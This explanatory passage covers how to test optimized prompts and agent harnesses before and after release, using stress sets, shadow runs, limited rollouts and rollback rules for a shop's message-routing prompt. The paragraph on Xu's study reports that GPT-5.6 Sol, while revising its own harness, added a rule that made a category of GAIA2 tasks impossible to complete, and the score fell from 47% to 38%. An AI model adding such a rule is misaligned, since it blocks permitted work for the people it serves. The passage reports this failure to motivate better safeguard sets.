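A stress set is a collection of examples that differ from the development set on purpose. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, built one by date from SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks that grows every month. They took search and selection tasks from releases up to February 2026 and used the March release as an ordinary test. The stress set was 107 tasks from July in five programming languages, whereas all the earlier tasks were in Python. VERSE, their addition to existing harness optimizers, lets the optimizer run a draft edit before submitting it. The best harness it produced scored 42.3% on the March tasks and 37.7% on the July ones. The strongest alternatives scored 39.2% and 29.3%, so VERSE led by 3.1 points on the ordinary test and 8.4 on the stress set.

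The puzzles in the TextReg experiments, with more objects than those used in the search, served the same purpose. For the shop, the set could include:

- the most recent messages, especially those from a redesigned website
- reports of gas smells and other dangerous faults, even if someone has to write them
- messages with two requests, poor spelling or another language

The shop should run the seed prompt on the same set and report each group separately, because an average can hide a complete failure on a small group. Ten invented messages about gas can't measure accuracy, but they can show whether the new prompt sends most of them to the wrong queue. If the shop then edits the prompt to fix that, those ten messages become development examples, and the shop needs new ones for testing.

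Xu's study includes a failure that such a set could have caught. After the main search, GPT-5.6 Sol continued to revise its harness for a new benchmark, and 20 previously solved tasks ran alongside the new ones as a safeguard. The last edit added a rule that made one category of tasks in GAIA2, one of the original benchmarks, impossible to complete, and the GAIA2 score fell from 47% to 38%. None of the 20 old tasks came from that category. If a category accounts for 5% of all tasks, a random sample of 20 will miss it 36% of the time, so a safeguard set should contain several examples of every category that matters.

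### Running both prompts on live traffic

In a shadow run, the shop keeps sorting messages with the old prompt and also runs the new one on the same messages, without acting on the new prompt's results. This tests the new prompt on real, current traffic at no risk to customers.

This comparison also needs little labelling. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive in a week and the two prompts choose different queues for 150 of them. Staff have to read only those 150, without knowing which prompt chose which queue, because on the other 850 both prompts are right or both are wrong. At two minutes per message, this takes five hours. If the new prompt is right on 95, the old one on 45 and neither on 10, the new prompt's accuracy is 5 points higher, with a standard error of 1.2 points. The same gain on the shop's 200 test messages had a standard error of 2.9 points. To estimate overall accuracy, staff would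 also have to label a sample of the 850.

A shadow run can't show how customers would respond to the drafted replies, because nobody sends them. It is also less realistic for an agent that takes actions. If the shop blocks a refund during the run, the run doesn't test how the agent would handle what happened next.

Next, the shop can run a limited rollout in which the new prompt handles a random 10% of customers. Assigning whole customers instead of single messages keeps a conversation from switching between prompts. The shop can then compare outcomes that neither the optimizer nor the judge has used, such as how often staff move a message to another queue or how many customers write again within a week. No prompt could have gained points in the search by exploiting these measures. They are still proxies, since staff may answer a misrouted message themselves without moving it. If a later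 search uses them as its metric, the shop will need other measures to check the result.

Different customers see the two prompts, so the comparison isn't paired and needs more data. Detecting a fall in moved messages from 25% to 20% with 80% power takes about 1,100 messages per prompt. At 1,000 messages a week, collecting that many for the new prompt would take 11 weeks if it handled 10% of messages and just over two weeks if it handled half. It makes sense to start with 10% to look for serious failures and then move to an even split to measure the gain.

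### Fixed versions and a rule for going back

As in the test on unused messages, the shop should keep the model, its settings, the parser and the judge the same during the comparison, and store their exact versions with each prompt. If the shop has to replace the judge model, it should have the new judge regrade saved outputs from both prompts. If the new judge grades the old outputs three points lower, a three-point drop in the live score the week of the switch is no reason to blame the prompt.

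The shop should also decide before release what would make it return to the old prompt. It might do so if, after 500 messages on each prompt, the share of messages that staff have moved is 5 percentage points higher for the new prompt, or as soon as the new prompt sends a gas report to the wrong queue. Without a rule, a team that has spent weeks on a prompt can easily explain away a bad result.

Checking the figures every day and acting on the first bad one raises the chance of a false alarm. The shop can avoid this by checking on set dates, or by using a sequential test such as the betting scheme in PACE. But a false alarm only lowers accuracy by a few points until the shop tries again, while a harmful prompt may affect thousands of customers. The shop can therefore require weaker evidence to go back to the old prompt than to switch to the new one. If the new prompt came with a new output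 format, the shop must restore the old parser together with the old prompt.

### Reported declines in production

Few public measurements show an optimized prompt passing its tests and then performing worse in live use. The measured losses described here, such as those on DeepSWE and GAIA2, all occurred on benchmarks. Wahi's field report, an unverified account of internal systems, mainly describes failures in the test suites. Estimating how common live failures are would require counts from many releases, including the successful ones.

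Live failures are hard to study. In the continual-learning study, Wang and colleagues point out that production feedback is often the record of a single run, with incomplete information about what went wrong and no way to reproduce it. Even a clear fall in live accuracy could come from harder messages, a different model or a stricter judge. A company that stops running the old prompt on release day can't separate these causes from a fault in the new prompt. Keeping the old prompt in use for a random 5% of customers would let the company compare the two for as long as the new prompt is in service.
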